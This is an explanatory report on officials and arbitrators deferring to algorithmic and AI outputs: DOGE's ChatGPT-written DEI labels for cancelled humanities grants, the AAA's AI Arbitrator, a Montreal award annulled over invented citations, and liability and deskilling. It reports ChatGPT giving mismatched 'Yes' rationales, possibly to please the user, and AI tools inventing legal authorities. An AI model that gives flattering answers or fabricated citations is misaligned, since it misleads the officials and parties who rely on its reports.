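Fox also wanted to find grants to cancel among those staff had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The descriptions fill 1,162 rows of a spreadsheet. Fox did not tell ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

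The words "at all" made the test very broad, but ChatGPT answered "Yes" even for some projects that did not meet it. One project studied how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", said that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the tag "#DEI". The explanation has no visible connection to diversity, equity or inclusion, and at about 170 characters it exceeded the length limit. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, saying that the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period.

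McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to satisfy him. She cites no test of this idea, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No". The prompt alone also explains many of the answers, because Fox had asked for any connection at all.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in lists that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a "DEI Rationale". He copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word. McDonald received these lists without learning that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and agreed that some of the rationales identified no link to DEI.

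### Notices over the chairman's name

On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that this was only a tactic to speed things up. In an email on 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare every grant whose own rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

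Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April. They came from outside NEH's official email system and carried McDonald's typed signature, which McDonald had allowed DOGE to use. DOGE had listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Most of the spared grants were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

The standard notice said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT's explanation, so a scholar who received it could not dispute the reason in the spreadsheet.

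### Would a different answer have saved a grant?

An output decides a case if a different output would have changed the result. If officials would have made the same decision anyway, they used the output only to justify it. A spreadsheet where every "Yes" sits next to a cancelled grant can look the same in both situations, so the grants without a "Yes" are more informative.

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has made the spreadsheets of staff ratings and DOGE's review available, according to its *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*. McMahon, who relied on the same records, counts 1,057 cancelled grants that officials had identified as related to DEI, which leaves about 420 on the cancellation lists that they had not. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so the 40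 or so grants that were kept should all be ones that officials had not identified as related to DEI.

| | Listed for cancellation | Spared | Share listed for cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Not marked as DEI | about 420 | about 40 | about 91% |

A grant without the DEI label therefore had roughly a one in eleven chance of survival. If officials had treated the marked grants like the unmarked ones, they would have spared about 90 of the 1,057. ChatGPT's labels may have changed the outcome in far fewer cases, because some of the marks came from NEH staff and few of the marked projects would have resembled the presidential papers that DOGE kept. But the calculation assumes that DOGE would have been just as severe without ready-made reasons, which is uncertain.

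McDonald's email is more direct evidence. He asked DOGE to treat the rationale as decisive when it showed no link to DEI, and DOGE refused. Fox and Cavanaugh treated a "Yes" as enough to cancel a grant but did not treat a "No" as enough to keep one. Adam Wolfson, another NEH leader, testified that the two had said they were also looking for grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate", as far as possible.

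Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT's answers affected which grants were cancelled. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with a "Yes". McMahon also compares two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature. According to McMahon, officials marked only the Chinese American project for termination. The different answers may well explain the different outcomes, but this is only one pair, chosen to illustrate discrimination.

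Fox never overruled a "Yes", but this also does not establish that he deferred to ChatGPT, since he testified that he agreed with the answers lawyers showed him. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. He considered the documentary DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He said this long after the cancellations, but it is consistent with the keywords he had chosen before he used ChatGPT. McDonald disagreed about this grant and several others, and DOGE cancelled them anyway. But he was deferring to Fox and Cavanaugh rather than to ChatGPT, since he did not know that it was involved.

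For most of the grants, then, officials seem to have used ChatGPT's output to justify a decision they had already made or would have made anyway. It could still have helped them carry out the decision. Writing 1,162 explanations by hand would have taken nearly 100 hours at five minutes each, and someone would have had to think about each project for at least those five minutes. With ChatGPT, Fox could give McDonald what looked like an individual assessment of each grant, even though no one had assessed the grants individually.

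### A human council that chairs nearly always followed

NEH's chairs had long accepted most recommendations from people. Congress requires the chair to wait for the advice of the National Council on the Humanities before deciding on most applications. The council's members include 26 private citizens appointed by the President. The chair may reject the council's advice, but Wolfson testified that chairs accepted it more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review behind it.

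Human advice can therefore have an acceptance rate this high too, and again the rate doesn't show how often chairs deferred. But chairs had better grounds for trusting the Council than McDonald had for trusting the DOGE lists. Outside experts and NEH staff reviewed each proposal before it reached the Council, and a chair with doubts knew whom to ask. McDonald had a sentence of unknown origin, based on a short description, and nobody went back to the application when he objected.

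### The government's defence

The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision and that DOGE had only advised him. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider" but could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. McMahon gave more weight to McDonald's email of 1 April. She held that DOGE had made the decisions and that Congress had given it no authority to do so.

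The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. It said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out relevant context in the descriptions, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She pointed out that courts punish lawyers who file briefs containing citations invented by AI, even though those lawyers could make the same excuse.

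McMahon placed the responsibility on the user of ChatGPT. That reasoning holds whether officials used its answers to choose which grants to cancel or only to justify choices they had already made. In the first case they had chosen to rely on the answers, and in the second they had even less reason to blame the software. OpenAI was not a defendant. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the European court had treated the producer of a credit score as a decision-maker when lenders relied on it heavily. The difference is reasonable, because SCHUFA sold its scores for judging borrowers, whereas Fox devised this use of ChatGPT himself.

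A more accurate model would not have made the cancellations lawful. The government opposed a class action partly by arguing that the court would have to check, grant by grant, whether the DEI label was right. McMahon found the labels' accuracy irrelevant because cancelling a grant for its perceived viewpoint violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech even if officials had perceived the viewpoint correctly. She also found that the labels often rested on race, religion or sex, as in the Colfax case, and that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

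The government's better argument was that it need not subsidize every kind of speech and that a new administration may change its priorities. McMahon accepted that NEH could set lawful priorities for future grants. KERA News (2026) quoted a complaint that the agency's new funding concentrates on America's founding generation "at the exclusion of other topics". But in April 2025, using a criterion that Congress had never enacted, DOGE withdrew grants that NEH had already awarded. Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture.

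The most difficult question was probably whether McMahon could hear the case. The government argued that the dispute over cancelled grants was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reverse a decision. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had at least partly accepted similar arguments about other grants. McMahon held that those cases were different because they involved claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. The humanities plaintiffs had won on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority, and they were not asking her to order payment.

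### Reinstatement without immediate payment

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. She awarded no damages and imposed no personal penalty on Fox or Cavanaugh, whom the plaintiffs had sued only in their official capacities.

NEH began offering to reinstate the grants in June. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), each recipient first had to submit a form confirming that they could still complete the project. They could draw money again once NEH issued a revised award notice, but the agency warned that processing all the requests might take several months. If recipients did not respond by 30 November 2026, NEH might close their awards.

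Reinstated projects receive extra time but no extra money. A grant due to end in July 2025 and reinstated at the end of June 2026 would now end on 31 January 2027. NEH will also reimburse eligible costs incurred while the grant was cancelled, which helps scholars who paid for the work themselves but not those who had to abandon it.

NEH's guidance describes reinstatement as compliance with the order and mentions no government appeal. The plaintiffs had themselves appealed in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS says that this appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and that the appeals court had scheduled arguments for 29 May 2026.

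## Language models that draft awards, rulings and official letters

The scholars who lost their humanities grants did not know that ChatGPT had supplied reasons for cancelling them. By contrast, since November 2025, companies in a construction dispute have been able to agree in advance to have a language model draft the decision. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs a private alternative to the courts, calls its product the AI Arbitrator. The draft has no legal force until a human arbitrator signs it. It then becomes a binding award that a court can enforce, even if the arbitrator has not changed a word.

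### From the parties' documents to a signed award

In arbitration, the parties let a neutral person settle their dispute outside court. The AAA at first limited its software to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, such as who should pay for a late delivery of steel beams. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), the AAA trained the software on more than 1,500 past construction awards, though Law360 (2025) puts the number at about 1,400. Bridget McCormack, who then led the AAA, said in The Verge's interview *The surprising case for AI judges* that about 20 *agents*, programs that each have their own task, share the work.

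The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both sides to consent. The claimant pays $2,500 to file, and the other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee. By agreeing, the parties "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The rules give no criteria for the choice, but the AAA will replace an arbitrator if a party objects to them for bias or a similar reason.

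The process has several stages, which the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* web page describes.

| What the software produces | Who can correct it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, evidence and legal authority | The parties |
| A summary of the whole case, with a timeline and key issues | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Summaries of the issues to decide | The arbitrator |
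| An analysis of each issue | The arbitrator |
| A draft award with brief reasons | The arbitrator |

The parties can therefore correct the software's account of what they argued, but they never see its analysis or its draft. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft award either, but there the arbitrator has normally written it.

The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The arbitrator also edits the issues before the software analyses them, and so has some control over the questions as well as the answers. But no published step has the arbitrator record a conclusion before reading the software's analysis.

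After the arbitrator signs, the parties have ten business days to point out clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider anything else, and the winner can ask a court to enter judgment on the award.

The AAA also uses this technology in a product with no legal force, the Resolution Simulator. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how the product applies the same kind of reasoning to one party's documents and produces a simulated outcome. Parties to a real case can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory. The same text could therefore help one company plan its case or legally require another to pay, just as a credit score of 695 may be one factor in a bank's decision or decide it outright.

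### How often arbitrators change the draft

The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions 20% to 25% faster and cost savings of 35% or more. According to Quinn Emanuel, it had issued no awards with the software by March 2026, so those figures came from tests rather than real cases.

The projections for speed are also inconsistent. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that comparable cases usually take 60 to 75 days and that the AAA expects the software to cut this to 30 to 45 days. A saving of 20% to 25% would cut it only to 45 to 60 days. The rules allow up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, between filing and the claimant's reply. The projection of 30 to 45 days therefore depends on parties filing before their deadlines, unless the AAA starts counting later than the filing date.

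The AAA's public materials give no figure for how often arbitrators change a draft, or how often they change which party wins. The second figure would be more useful, since an arbitrator could reword every draft without changing any result. The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would want to know whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the software's decision in each case.

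*All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) reports the closest the AAA has come to an answer, which is that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with another human as with the software. This is a reasonable standard for the quality of the drafts, but it does not show what arbitrators do after reading one. Suppose two arbitrators working separately would name different winners in 20% of cases, and an arbitrator working alone would disagree with the software just as often. If arbitrators who see the draft change the winner in only 5% of cases, the deference rate is 1 − (5 ÷ 20), or 75%. The AAA could estimate the 20% from its trials and count the 5% in its records.

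### The Montreal award

An arbitrator can also use a language model without telling the parties or following any agreed process. In August 2025 the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot ruled for a Quebec health authority in its dispute with a clinic. The clinic and an association of residential care providers then asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award (*Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award*, 2026).

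Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the arbitral award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, and calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). Jeanniot was responsible for checking the text, and would have discovered the problem by looking up any one citation.

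The judge did not object to AI itself. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if the arbitrator used AI only minimally or for secondary tasks, but here the invented sources were central to the reasoning. Sookman (2026) explains that the ruling rests on the old principle that "he who decides must hear". People who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) reports the court's finding that Jeanniot had in effect delegated writing his reasons to a third party.

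The false citations made it obvious that nobody had checked the draft properly. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect this without such glaring errors. An arbitrator who signs an unread draft with genuine citations has delegated just as much as Jeanniot did. As models invent fewer cases, courts will lose their most obvious evidence of careless review, whether or not reviewers have become more careful.

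### Judges, clerks and officials

Feiner reports that at least two US federal judges had to admit in 2025 that generative AI had led them to issue orders containing made-up facts, and that they adopted new policies afterwards. Whoever reviewed those orders had missed the errors. Lawyers could find the mistakes because the orders were public, but arbitration is usually confidential, which makes it hard to know how many arbitrators use these tools.

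Court staff also use language models for less visible work. A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen of Stanford, which Feiner describes, found that judges or their staff used AI to build case timelines and search exhibits. Some used it for riskier tasks, such as legal analysis or predicting the outcome. A timeline is fairly easy to check against the file, but a judge may have to redo most of the research to check a legal analysis properly.

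Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has argued for using language models openly. In 2024 he was considering whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" extended to an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT, and its reply was that installing one could count as landscaping. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom proposed that judges could use such answers alongside dictionaries if they published their questions and the replies. The losing side could then check whether the judge had asked a leading question. In the humanities case, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to sue before they could read Fox's prompt.

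Ho objects that a language model is not a reference work on how Americans use words, because its developers' training choices also shape its answers. Newsom himself later noticed that a model could give slightly different answers to the same question, which he thought resembled the natural variation in how people speak. That is a reasonable defence of using a model to interpret "landscaping", but not of using one to decide which party should pay.

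AAA guidance says arbitrators who use AI outside the association's own product must exercise independent judgment, check the output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The article also describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a 2024 dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, so it did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute or whether doing so would have mattered.

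Jeanniot could at least check his own award, unlike the humanities agency's chairman, who did not know that a model had written any of the reasons he received.

### A reasoned answer with no visible cutoff

A draft award explains why a supplier should win but, unlike a credit score, doesn't show how close the supplier came to losing. A score of 695 comes with no argument, but anyone who knows the cutoff is 700 can see that the applicant missed it by five points.

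The explanation can help or hinder the person reviewing it. An arbitrator can check each reason against the contract, whereas a loan officer given only a score has no reasons to check. But an arbitrator who distrusts a draft must also rebut the draft's reasons, while a loan officer who distrusts a score needs only a reason to depart from it. The reasons in the draft may not be the ones that produced the result. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge quoted by Feiner, doubts that current tools can reliably explain how they reached a decision.

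The answer may also depend on which model wrote it. Federico Ast and two others from the dispute platform Kleros tested this on 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Panels of human jurors had already decided them. The researchers gave three models the same files, instructions and decision rules as the jurors, and published the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

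| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Of the three, Opus 4.7 came closest to the jurors. Its successor reached the same result in 88 cases, or 89%, but two models that ruled for the company this often would agree on about 82% of cases by chance. Ten of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 lost under its successor, while only one customer went from losing to winning.

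In one of these cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication records linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated the missing records as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. Both views of the burden of proof are defensible. Ast and his co-authors found that the newer version applied its view more consistently, so a model can become more consistent while moving decisions in one side's favour.

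The article reports no repeat run of the same version, so some of the changes might be random. Random changes would probably go each way about equally often, though, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would then occur by chance only about once in 85 tries. The results may not apply to the AAA's software, which uses detailed prompts and a restricted set of legal sources. Kleros sells dispute resolution by panels, and its staff recommend panels of several models as one remedy. A panel would reduce the effect of one model's peculiarities but would not correct a tendency that all its members share.

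A company that knew which model favoured it could name that model in its contracts. Ast and his co-authors therefore want dispute-resolution bodies to disclose which model and version they use and let parties challenge the choice. The AAA's rules state that the version of the rules in force on the filing date governs a case, but they have no similar provision for the software. By December 2026, the AAA's website linked to notes for release 1.6 of the software.

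A prompt's wording can affect the output as much as the model's version. ChatGPT would probably have answered "Yes" less often if Fox had asked about each grant's main purpose. Changing a few words in a prompt may be enough to make a language model stricter, and the affected person never reads that prompt. By contrast, a lender that wants to refuse more people has to raise its cutoff, which an auditor can see.

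### What the time saving costs

The human arbitrator in an AAA case starts from organized summaries instead of what might be hundreds of pages of documents. Much of the saving comes from not reading those pages, but reading them is also how an arbitrator would form an independent view. An arbitrator who reads only the summaries still has full authority to rewrite the award, but is in much the same position as the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

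The rules allow five business days for the award after the parties' deadline for feedback. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. At an illustrative $400 an hour, the whole fee would buy about six hours of an arbitrator's time. That may be enough for a simple dispute over a delivery date, but it would make an arbitrator reluctant to start again from the documents because a draft seemed slightly wrong.

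A randomized trial could measure how much a draft influences the arbitrator who reads it, starting with the 11 disputes on which the two versions of Claude disagreed. Researchers could give some arbitrators the older version's draft, some the newer version's, and some only the file, to see how they decide without a draft. If 75% of arbitrators with the older version's draft ruled for the customer, compared with 35% of those with the newer version's, the choice of draft would have changed the decision of about two in five.

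The earlier experiments with scores suggest the effect could be large or small. A table swayed federal parole board members, but a change of model hardly affected university admissions officers. Neither group received written reasons. Such reasons could make a draft more persuasive or make its mistakes easier to find.

McCormack defends the software partly by pointing to how badly the existing system works. On the Michigan Supreme Court she reviewed about 2,000 applications a year, and she says that in many of them the lower appeals court had failed to rule on one of the issues. Developers can make the software address every issue and prompt the parties to say whether it has understood them. She had underestimated how much parties would value that. In a 2022 study that Feiner cites, people rated hypothetical human judges as fairer than AI judges, but thought it fairer to be heard by an AI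 judge than not to be heard at all.

Cost is probably the better argument. McCormack says that 92% of Americans cannot afford help with their legal problems, and that even large builders drop small claims that are not worth pursuing. For those claims, the alternative to a lightly reviewed draft is no decision at all. The argument is weaker where an arbitrator would otherwise have read the whole file, because the parties would give up some scrutiny to save money. Under the AAA's current rules, both sides can choose whether to do that. If the AAA extends the software to consumer disputes, a consumer who accepts a company's standard contract would have much less choice.

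### Whether courts will enforce the award

The parties' consent protects an AI-drafted award from some challenges, but not all. Countries enforce one another's arbitration awards under the New York Convention, a treaty that refers to awards "made by arbitrators". Akin Gump warns that a losing party might argue that software, not an arbitrator, made the award, or that enforcing it would violate a country's public policy. The human arbitrator's review makes these arguments harder to win. The EU's AI Act treats some systems used in arbitration as high-risk and requires their users to arrange human oversight.

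American courts may be more forgiving than Quebec's. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, they can set aside an award for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but they generally cannot re-examine the reasoning. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a single invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. Another professor, Amy Schmitz, thinks enforcement would be questionable if no human had approved the award. If both are right, an award that a human approved without reading closely could well be enforced.

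California's Senate voted in January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks a state law banning AI from arbitration altogether could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. Even if a ban on delegation were valid, someone would still have to prove that an arbitrator had delegated the decision and not just the drafting, which is the difficulty Simson identified.

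In Law360, the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler expect challenges to awards like these to focus partly on whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. The AAA's rules make that hard to investigate. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses, and neither the AAA nor the arbitrator can be held liable for anything connected with the case. A party may request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential, and it does not show parties the draft during the case. Comparing the draft with the signed award would show what the arbitrator had changed, though it would not prove how carefully the arbitrator had read the file.

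## Liability, standardization and deskilling compared across the cases

An arbitrator who signs an AI draft, a lender who follows a credit score and a pilot who obeys a collision warning all defer to a calculation, but they would face different consequences for refusing.

| Output | Who gave it force | Kind of authority | Cost of an override | Who bears errors | Later reduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
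| Life tables for reserves | Massachusetts legislature | Formal | Insurer cannot sell policies | Policyholders, insurers | Partly, from 2017 |
| Ogden Tables | Law Lords, 1998 | Default; discount rate formal | Judge must justify it | Claimants or defendants | No |
| FICO scores | Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae | De facto, then a condition of sale | Lender may have to keep the loan | Borrowers, lenders, investors | 620 minimum ended in 2025 |
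| SCHUFA scores | German lenders | De facto | Unknown | Refused applicants | Court ruling, 2023 |
| Federal parole grid | Parole Board, then Congress | Formal default | Written reasons | Prisoners, crime victims | Sentencing guidelines followed |
| Virginia risk score | Legislature | Advice | None | Defendants, crime victims | Never strong |
| Kentucky risk score | Legislature | Formal default | A short reason | Defendants, crime victims | Effect wore off |
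| PATTERN | Congress | Formal | Prisoner must petition | Prisoners, crime victims | No |
| VioGén | Spanish Interior Ministry | De facto | More police work | Women at risk | Lowest label dropped in 2025 |
| Collision warnings | Aviation authorities | Formal | Crew takes responsibility | Everyone on both aircraft | No |
| GPS on the Royal Majesty | The officers' own habits | De facto | Almost none | Crew, cruise line | No |
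| ORION | UPS managers | Employer's order | A worse performance measure | Drivers, UPS | Limits on discipline, 2023 |
| Trading programs | Firms and exchanges | Formal once a trade is final | No time for one | Firms, other traders | Order limits, price bands |
| nH Predict | naviHealth's staff targets, patients allege | Disputed | A missed target | Patients | Partly, in 2023 |
| ChatGPT's grant labels | DOGE officials | Mostly a justification | None found | Grant holders | Court ruling, 2026 |
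| AI Arbitrator | Both parties, by consent | Formal once signed | Arbitrator's extra time | Losing party | Too recent |

Authority rarely returned to one person's unaided judgment. When Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score, another calculation replaced it. Most of the clear reductions in an output's authority came from outside the office that used it, through courts, regulators or a union contract. Kentucky is the exception, because its judges stopped following the recommendation.

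### Blame for refusing and blame for following

The liability-shifting explanation predicts that officials' decisions will change with the risk of blame. Kentucky fits this prediction best, since judges there became more lenient once a recommendation appeared beside risk levels that many of them could already see. Mortgage lenders also followed Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's policies more closely after the companies made them buy back more loans.

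Liability explains other cases poorly. When federal parole examiners departed from their grid, they chose earlier release slightly more often than later release, even though mistaken early releases are the ones that make the news. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted the GPS display although they were still responsible for checking it, so following it gave them no protection.

Fear of blame can also lead officials to override an output. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* cites research finding that after a highly publicized event, such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime, judges in unrelated cases became more likely to impose harsher conditions than the score suggested. The paper's own interviews with 27 judges in four large US courts found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who does this uses the score as protection from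 blame without deferring to it, but override statistics count the decision as agreement.

Experiments on malpractice test more directly whether following a machine protects a professional. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and then harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants, including 248 physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The patient had ovarian cancer and received either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the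 same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated the doctor's choice 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Among German physicians, the increase was 0.76 points for the unusual dose and a statistically insignificant 0.24 for the standard one. Among German adults, it was 0.30 for the standard dose and almost nothing for the unusual one. Following the output therefore offers some protection, but so does following custom. When the two conflicted, participants rated both choices about equally.

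These differences are modest and come from a single invented case, and even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale. They also reflect how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred, which may differ from how doctors expect to be judged.

In a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, AI results swayed mock jurors more when they contradicted the radiologist than when they agreed. The case was one of several put to more than 1,300 people, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). With no AI involved, just over 56% sided with the patient. If the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a drop of about 6 points. If the AI had found it, nearly 75% did, a rise of almost 19 points.

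A radiologist who knew these figures would have a strong reason to act on every alarm and only a weak one to rely on the AI's negative results. But both lawsuits in the study concerned missed findings. Jurors might also sympathize with a patient who had needless surgery after a false alarm, which would give radiologists a reason not to act on every alarm. When both radiologist and AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient to a third. In a later mock trial with nearly 300 jurors, reactions also depended on how the radiologist had used the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

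### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what looks like the opposite of liability shifting. Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

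One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who then stalled the aircraft, killing 228 people. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

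Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not have seen the fault, and months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of the accidents. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern in public blame, so they do not show how common that pattern is or how courts would divide liability.

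The two arguments are compatible because institutions give people different instructions. An employer or regulator that orders staff to follow an output takes on part of the blame for it. If it tells them to use the output but keep checking it, it can later fault them for not checking. The Royal Majesty's second officer and the Montreal arbitrator were both blamed for relying on an output because each had a duty to verify it. A pilot who obeys a collision warning against a controller's instruction is in a much safer legal position. Liability can therefore explain deference to rules and official recommendations, but it explains little about why people have also deferred when they still had a duty to check.

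### Coordination and comparison

Standardization covers two different needs. Crews on a collision course need compatible manoeuvres, while investors who buy mortgages need a way to compare them.

A binding rule is justified when an output coordinates people's actions, because overriding it can be dangerous even for someone who is right on the facts. A pilot who overrides a collision warning can still cause a collision, because the other crew is following its own warning. The case for a binding rule is weaker when the output only makes cases comparable, as a credit score does. A lender who correctly judges that a borrower with a score of 610 will repay has made a good loan, and can keep it even if the departure from the standard means nobody will buy it.

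If people use an output because they need to compare things, we would expect them to keep using it after they stop believing it. This happened with FICO scores and the Black–Scholes formula, and accuracy cannot explain it. English courts likewise prefer a national life table to regional ones that would predict better, partly to avoid more litigation.

The people who write a standard can also shape it to favour themselves. Farrell and Fourcade note that American grain buyers created categories that favoured buyers over farmers. Lawyers for both sides help to write the Ogden Tables, but borrowers had no part in choosing the credit-score cutoffs of 620 and 660.

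Burk (2021), in *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, argues that a widely used measure can also create the facts it is meant to describe. For example, a borrower with a low score may be charged more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay, so the score may help cause the default it predicts. Burk's wider claim, that such measures will turn into moral and legal judgments, is mostly a forecast. The options market gives firmer evidence for the basic idea, since prices moved towards the formula's values partly because traders used it.

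Standardization does not explain why Spanish police accept VioGén's scores or why naviHealth's staff kept to a forecast, because no other organization needed those numbers to trade or coordinate. It also explains rules better than behaviour, since pilots often respond late or incorrectly to collision warnings, even though the need for coordination is the strongest argument for following them of any of the cases.

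### Whether skill disappeared first

Few institutions have looked for signs of deskilling, such as overrides becoming rarer as older staff retire. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen, and Zhou reviews their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). After introducing the software, the centres used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage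 points). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI was introduced, and the two groups differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of 28 years' experience lost a lasting skill in three months. They may instead have become less attentive on the days without AI. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

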